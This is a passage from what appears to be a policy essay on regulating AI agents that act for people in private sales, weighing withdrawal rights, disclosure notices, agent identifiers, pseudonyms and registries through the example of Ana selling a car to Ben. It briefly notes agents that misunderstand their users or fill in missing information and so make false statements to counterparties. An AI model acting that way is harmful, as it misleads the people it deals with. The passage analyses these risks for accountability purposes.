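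A right to return the car within a week would let him back out after the sale. He could spend $150 on an inspection, find the damage and recover his $12,000 without proving that anyone lied. EU consumer law offers a model. People who buy online from a business usually have 14 days to withdraw, and up to 12 months more if the business fails to tell them about this right. A similar extension would give operators a strong reason to send the notice.

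The EU rule does not cover private sales, and extending it to them would burden honest sellers. Ana could not safely spend the money for a week, and Ben could return the car just because he changed his mind. She might prefer to disclose the agent at the start, which would take one sentence but might lower her price.

The agent's software should also send the notice automatically, because Ana has a motive to skip it. But the agent may not know about a sale if Ben paid Ana in person. The rule could instead require a notice whenever a conversation ended or went quiet for a week. This would also reach people who wrote to the agent but did not buy. But the notice would come too late for anyone who had confided in the agent, as it did in the Zurich experiment.

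The duty to answer has the opposite problem, because it helps only people who think to ask. Software could ask on their behalf. If agents had to respond to a standard question, Ben's email program could send it to every stranger who wrote to him. Anyone with such a program would in effect get disclosure at the start, and human senders would not have to answer.

### Blocking, tracking and agents without plates

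Visible identifiers make it easier to refuse agents or charge them more. The Warner bill would restrain only large platforms. For other services, Chan and colleagues recommended in 2024 that agents without an ID should still get access, perhaps with limits on how fast they can use the service. It is reasonable to treat Ben differently, because a private buyer who prefers to deal with people harms nobody by refusing an agent, whereas a dominant shop that refuses every agent can limit what its customers can use.

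A permanent identifier also works like a tracking cookie. Shops could pool what they know about K7-4921 to work out what its user buys and how much she will pay. The obvious remedy is to use a different identifier with each counterparty. Austria's national identity system gives people a separate pseudonym for each area of life, and *bpK#* (2026) explains that the central authority must be able to identify someone who abuses one pseudonym without exposing that person in other areas. But the system's operator may still see a great deal. South and colleagues acknowledge that a company checking tokens through OpenID Connect could follow an agent from one service to the next.

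A registrar's list of who uses which agent would attract thieves and governments. Splitting the list, as China does, means a thief has to break into two databases. Keeping the halves in different countries would also give some protection against any one government, but Ben would need help from two legal systems to pursue a $3,000 claim. Chan and colleagues also warn that less anonymity could discourage whistleblowers, and conclude that identity binding does not suit every use of agents. A law could require identity binding for sales and payments but exempt an agent that passes documents to a journalist.

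The hardest objection is that dishonest users will not register. They can choose a provider that doesn't issue IDs, or run an agent themselves. Services that agents need, such as telephone companies and payment networks, could refuse to deal with agents that have no ID. But an agent without an ID is harder to spot than a car without a plate, because it looks like a person. To catch it, a service would have to make its human customers prove that they are human, and they would lose some anonymity. Payment is the most practical place for such a check because people already identify themselves to their banks, whereas they don't have to identify themselves to write to Ben's inbox.

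Dishonest users could also borrow or steal someone else's identifier. Chan, Kolt and colleagues therefore advise investigators not to treat an ID as the only or conclusive evidence. Signing every message would stop a stranger from copying Ana's reference, but a stranger who broke into her laptop could still use her agent's key.

Identifiers are still useful despite these problems, just as number plates are useful even though some are stolen. Many false statements will come from ordinary people whose agents misunderstood them or filled in missing information, and from sellers who told a convenient lie without planning a fraud. Ana, who is selling one car with an agent she got from someone else, is much more likely to leave its identifier on than to find out how to remove it.
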